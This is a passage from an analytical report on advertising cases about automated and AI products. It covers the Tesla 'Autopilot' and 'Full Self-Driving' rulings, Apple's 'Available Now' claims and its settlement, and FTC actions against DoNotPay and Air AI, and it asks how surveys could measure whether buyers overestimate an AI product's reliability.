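What buyers understood was harder to establish. According to WardsAuto, the DMV gave the judge user complaints and examples from Tesla's website, emails and social media. Electrek (2025) reported before the hearing that the DMV planned to call two witnesses, the officer who had investigated the advertising and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor on the SAE committee on automated driving, who was to testify about the field's terminology. Smith is well placed to explain what "self-driving" means to engineers and regulators, but that is weak evidence of what it means to car buyers.

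The judge also considered surveys that asked people who had seen Tesla's claims whether they thought a Tesla could drive itself (Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*). Tesla hired its own polling expert. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, Tesla's poll found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. This figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from the opinion part of an article that is scathing about Tesla, and "partly confused" could cover many beliefs. Electrek also gives no rate for a control group, so the figure does not show how much of the confusion came from the names. Still, Tesla had an incentive to design a poll that found little confusion, so a figure this high is more persuasive than it would be from the DMV.

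The surveys mattered less for "Full Self-Driving" than for "Autopilot". The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", so it mattered little how many people believed it. "Autopilot" was ambiguous, so she had to decide what a reasonable person could take it to mean. She found that such a person could believe a car on Autopilot does not need their constant, undivided attention, and she placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity.

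In its later lawsuit, Tesla objects that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars were safe to drive with nobody at the wheel. Believing they were safe to drive that way is more extreme than the belief the judge described, and probably far less common. In Teoh's survey, eight times as many drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot" on as thought it safe to nap. Tesla and the DMV could therefore accept the same survey and still disagree about whether the name misleads, unless they first agreed on which belief would show that it does.

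### Why the DMV did not need a deceived customer

Tesla responded to the ruling by saying that "not one single customer" had reported a problem. The judge had already addressed this argument, writing that the DMV's authority over advertising "does not depend on evidence that any particular advertising actually has deceived" anyone, and that the department may act to prevent deception before it happens (*Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*). The FTC's "likely to mislead" standard also doesn't require proof that anyone was deceived.

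A lack of complaints would be poor evidence in any case, because a driver who wrongly thinks the car needs little attention has no reason to complain until something goes wrong, which may take years. Tesla's meaning is also unclear, since WardsAuto lists user complaints among the DMV's examples. Tesla may have meant that no customer testified.

The judge considered making Tesla compensate buyers but decided against it, because the case had not established any measurable financial loss and calculating one would have been impractical. As under the Lanham Act, stopping the advertising required less evidence than compensation would have.

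### Tesla's other objections

Tesla had long said that its warnings told drivers to stay attentive. According to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*, the DMV replied that fine print elsewhere does not excuse a prominent misleading term. Partly because of Tesla's feature names, California had also passed a law against leading a reasonable person to think that a partly automated car is self-driving. A warning in the manual is a weak defence under such a law, because the law is aimed at the names themselves.

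During the case, Tesla changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted the new name. Putting the disclosure in the name ensures that people see it, but neither of the DMV's announcements cites evidence of how buyers understand it. They could take "supervised" to mean watching the road constantly or glancing up now and then. A survey like Teoh's could inexpensively compare how people understand the name with and without the extra word.

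Tesla also argued that its statement about trips with "no action required" described a future intention. The judge disagreed because the sentence was in the present tense. Tesla's lawyers made a similar argument in a Miami trial over a fatal crash, saying that remarks about driving without human involvement described future rather than current technology.

According to Electrek, Tesla also argued that "no reasonable person" could take the name Full Self-Driving literally. This is close to a puffery defence, and it fits badly with the argument about the future, because if buyers knew the name wasn't literal, Tesla had little need to explain when it would come true.

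Tesla's constitutional objections had less to do with buyers. The company claimed that the First Amendment protected its marketing and that it was entitled to a jury, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025). American courts do not protect misleading commercial speech, so the free-speech defence depended largely on whether the names misled people, which the judge was already deciding. The jury demand is stronger on grounds of fairness, because the DMV both brought the accusation and had the final say over the judge's proposed decision.

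Finally, Tesla complained that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 without acting (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023)). The DMV's inaction doesn't show whether drivers understood the names, though a company might reasonably feel aggrieved at being pursued over names its regulator had tolerated for years.

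The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend the sales licence. Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing by February 17, 2026, and so avoided any suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had sued to reverse the ruling a few days earlier. Even a company certain of winning in court might change a name to avoid a month without sales in its largest American market, so dropping "Autopilot" is not an admission that Tesla misled anyone.

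### Proving that buyers saw the claim

Unlike a regulator, buyers who sue as a group for refunds usually have to show that nearly all of them encountered the advertisement. *Class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (Tushnet, 2025) describes how a federal court in California handled this requirement in August 2025.

The lead plaintiff said he had paid an extra $8,000 because Tesla stated that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving and that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States within about a year. Tesla had put the hardware statement on its Autopilot web page from October 2016 to August 2024, as well as in a blog post, a newsletter and an earnings call. The court reasoned that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would first read the company's description of it, particularly as Tesla has no independent dealers and does little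 conventional advertising. It therefore accepted that the class had seen the hardware statement, but only for the period when it was on the website.

The plaintiff's case on the cross-country drive failed at this step. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had made the promise only four times, and two of his tweets about it drew roughly 2,000 and 300 engagements. Musk has more than 200 million followers, but that figure does not show how many buyers of the software had read either tweet.

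Tesla produced traffic data suggesting that only a few thousand people visited the relevant pages each month. The court found that nearly every buyer could still have seen them, because most visitors to a car company's website are not there to buy self-driving software. The useful figure would have been the share of buyers who opened those pages before ordering. A company that sells an AI agent by subscription could often get that figure directly from its records.

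The court had no survey of what buyers understood. To show that the hardware statement was material, the plaintiff called a marketing expert, who cited the credibility of Tesla and Musk, the consistency of the message across channels, how central it was to the product and how clear the promise was. These are good reasons to expect the statement to matter to buyers, but they don't measure whether it did. In response, Tesla pointed to a "handful" of customers who had taken the statement as puffery. The court gave them little weight because the legal test is objective, and by the same logic, a handful of customers who took the statement literally would not have proved that it was more than puffery.

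The court's treatment of disclaimers is more useful for AI products. Tesla had said on its website that the feature depended on validation and regulatory approval, and had described the technology as driver assistance in its manuals. The court noted that a buyer could believe these statements and still believe the car already had the necessary hardware. The warnings did not address the disputed claim about hardware. Similarly, the line "Courier asks before it spends money" would not correct a false belief about how often Courier, a hypothetical agent, books the wrong flight.

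In certifying the class, the court decided only that common evidence could answer the main questions. It did not find that the hardware statement was false or that it deceived anyone. Tesla appealed the certification, and the drivers were still defending it in April 2026 (Chiem, 2026, *Tesla Drivers Urge 9th Circ. To Preserve False Ad Class*).

### Blaming a name for a driver's inattention

The Miami trial came closest to connecting a product's marketing with over-reliance. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, told jurors that statements about driving without human involvement can encourage complacency. She said the name "Autopilot" alone creates "a mismatch in the consumer's head" (Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California’s Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025)). The jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla in August 2025, and a federal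 judge upheld it in February 2026.

The verdict doesn't prove that drivers were misled, although Electrek treats it as proof. The plaintiffs also argued that the system's design was defective, and a jury can find a design dangerous without deciding what its name suggests. Cummings's explanation is plausible and fits the driving experiments, in which an enthusiastic description led people to take their hands and feet off the controls more. Those experiments can support the general claim that marketing changes how people drive, but neither they nor an expert's inference from the name can establish what a particular driver believed on the day of a crash.

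### Apple's "Available Now"

In April 2025, the National Advertising Division examined Apple's web page for Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers. The words "Available Now" appeared above descriptions of the features, including a more capable version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The division concluded that the page conveyed that all these features came with the iPhone 16 at its launch. Apple had released some of them in stages over the following months and had still not released the new Siri.

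The division reached this reading without a survey. "Available Now" is an express claim, so nobody needed to ask readers what it means. The only real doubt was whether they would apply it to everything below it on the page, which depends on the layout. Apple had explained the timing in footnotes and small print, but the division found these not prominent or close enough to the claim. A survey might have shown that some readers noticed the footnotes, but it is very unlikely to have shown that hardly anyone applied the heading to the list beneath it.

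Apple had also run a video demonstrating the new Siri, which it withdrew during the inquiry. It said it disagreed with part of the decision but would follow the recommendations. The evidence about the product consisted of release dates, and no one had to test how often Siri understood a request. "Available Now" would have been true if Apple had released the new Siri on time, even if it had failed at half of what people asked.

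### What a 5.5% price premium measures

Buyers sued Apple over the same promises. Peter Landsheft filed the first case in March 2025, and the court later combined it with seven others. The plaintiffs argued that Apple had misled people into paying more for their iPhones (The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026)). A survey for the plaintiffs estimated this price premium at 5.5%, or about $44 on an $800 phone.

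Price-premium surveys usually ask people to choose between versions of a product with different features and prices. If enough people pick an $840 phone with the new Siri over an $800 phone without it, the researcher can infer roughly how much the feature is worth to them. A premium above zero is good evidence of materiality and gives the court a way to calculate damages, which the judge in the DMV case did not have.

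A price premium does not show that anyone overestimated Siri's reliability. Suppose one buyer expects the new Siri to handle 95 of 100 requests correctly and another expects 60, and both would pay $44 more for it. The survey records the same premium for both, although only one of them may be wrong. The survey also doesn't show that iPhone buyers had seen Apple's advertisements, because the researcher tells respondents about the feature. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case partly because the plaintiffs had not alleged that they relied on any particular statement.

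The 5.5% is disputable even as an estimate of loss. The amount people would pay for a feature may differ from the amount they were charged for it, and Apple launched the iPhone 16 at the same $799 starting price as the iPhone 15. The plaintiffs could reply that Apple would have had to charge less without the promised features. The survey alone can't settle that, because the answer also depends on Apple's costs and its competitors' prices.

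Researchers could adapt the method to reliability by offering a choice between agents that complete 70, 80 or 90 of 100 tasks correctly, at different monthly prices, and estimating how much buyers would pay for each additional ten correct tasks. This would show whether a reliability claim is material and how much a buyer lost by believing it. They would still need a perception survey to find out which number the advertisement led people to expect.

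Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle its case. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) records that Apple denies wrongdoing, that the court had not certified a class for trial and that Apple had delivered more than 20 Apple Intelligence features. It also forbids the parties to suggest "that anything had been proven as to Apple's course of conduct". According to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*, one of the reasons the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the court for settling was that Apple had marketed the phones through many non-traditional channels, which would have made it harder to prove which marketing each buyer had seen. Tesla's buyers faced the same difficulty.

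About 36 million phone owners are eligible for payments of $25 to $95 per device, according to The Next Web. That range reflects how many people are likely to claim, not how badly Apple misled each of them. If all 36 million claimed, the $250 million fund would pay less than $7 per phone, even before lawyers' fees. People can now submit claims, but the court has not given final approval (AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple’s $250 Million Settlement*). 9to5Mac reports that the approval hearing is on September 29, 2027.

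### A robot lawyer and automated income

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers they could "generate perfectly valid legal documents in no time". In 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had no good basis for such claims about its software's skill. According to the complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether the software performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its output.

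The FTC relied on the wording of DoNotPay's claims and did not survey subscribers. The statement about valid documents makes it harder to dismiss "robot lawyer" as a joke. The FTC also did not publish a failure rate. Its legal theory would be the same whether 5% or 50% of DoNotPay's documents had serious defects, because it alleged that the company made the claim without evidence.

DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. It paid $193,000, agreed to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and may not advertise that it performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The case is a good precedent for making a company produce its tests, but it doesn't show how many subscribers believed they were getting a lawyer's work or how many relied on a bad document.

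In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that it claimed could hold telephone conversations like a person and take over the work of sales and customer-service staff. A researcher could test this claim about autonomy and competence by having the software handle several hundred recorded enquiries. But much of the FTC's complaint concerns money. It alleges that Air AI made false promises about buyers' earnings and refunds, and that some small businesses lost as much as $250,000.

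In a similar case, the FTC alleged that Growth Cave, which sold programmes for earning money from online courses, misled customers about their likely income and about how much of the work its AI software would do for them.

Earnings are a poor measure of an agent's reliability. A perfect telephone agent earns nothing for a business with no one to call, and an agent that mishandles a fifth of its calls may still be profitable if each sale is worth enough. If nearly all of a company's customers lose money, that is strong evidence against its income claims, but it doesn't show whether the software failed, the business idea was bad or the customers received too little help.

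### British guidance on AI assistants

The UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), issued guidance on advertisements for AI assistants in August 2026. The guidance covers how existing rules apply and doesn't decide any complaint. In *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, the ASA explains that it can rule only on how an advertisement presents an AI product, not on what the product does.

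The guidance's most relevant example is an assistant that claims to work out the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph. The advertiser would need evidence that the assistant is accurate. Without it, the advertisement could be misleading, or irresponsible if it led people to eat badly. Accuracy is a matter of degree, and an app that is usually within 5% of the true calorie count and one that is often wrong by half both "calculate" the calories. The guidance does not say how accurate the assistant must be.

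The ASA is less strict about productivity claims. It suggests that they may be obvious exaggeration or plainly subjective, and compares them with an insurance advertisement's claim that the product "really solves your problems". The comparison suits a slogan like "get more done", but it works less well for an agent that acts on its user's behalf. "Handles your inbox" describes a job the product either does properly or doesn't, and a customer may rely on that claim when deciding what to check.

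The guidance also advises companies not to imply that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist. According to the guidance, the ASA has already ruled against one AI product for making medical claims without authorisation and discouraging essential treatment. As with DoNotPay, the concern is that an advertisement uses a profession's reputation to make a product seem competent. In the experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, describing a chatbot as a trained professional did raise people's expectations of it.

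### Why claims of degree rarely reach a decision

Most of these cases concern whether something exists, has been released or makes money, and such claims are easy to disprove. The DMV needed Tesla's system classification and the National Advertising Division needed Apple's release dates, both on record. To show that an agent advertised as highly reliable fails too often, a regulator would need a survey of what reliability figure readers took from the advertisement and a few hundred test runs of the version on sale at the time.

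The FTC avoided most of that work in DoNotPay and in Workado, the clearest recent case about degree, by asking what evidence each company held. This is a sensible way to enforce the law, but it only documents missing tests and doesn't produce the two figures a researcher needs to calculate overestimation.

The small number of decisions about reliability is therefore poor evidence that companies describe it honestly. Agencies choose cases they can afford and expect to win, so they would bring few reliability cases even if exaggeration were common. For the same reason, the FTC's success against DoNotPay doesn't suggest that it would usually win a dispute over whether an agent succeeds 80% or 90% of the time.

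The size of a settlement is also hard to interpret. If each of the 36 million phones had cost $800 and carried a 5.5% premium, buyers would have overpaid by about $1.6 billion in total, and Apple's $250 million settlement was roughly 16% of that. Apple might have settled for this amount because it saw about a one-in-six chance of losing the full $1.6 billion. It might also have expected to lose but thought a court would award far less than the survey implied, or have wanted to keep its engineers' emails out of a trial. These explanations imply very different things about how many buyers Apple misled.
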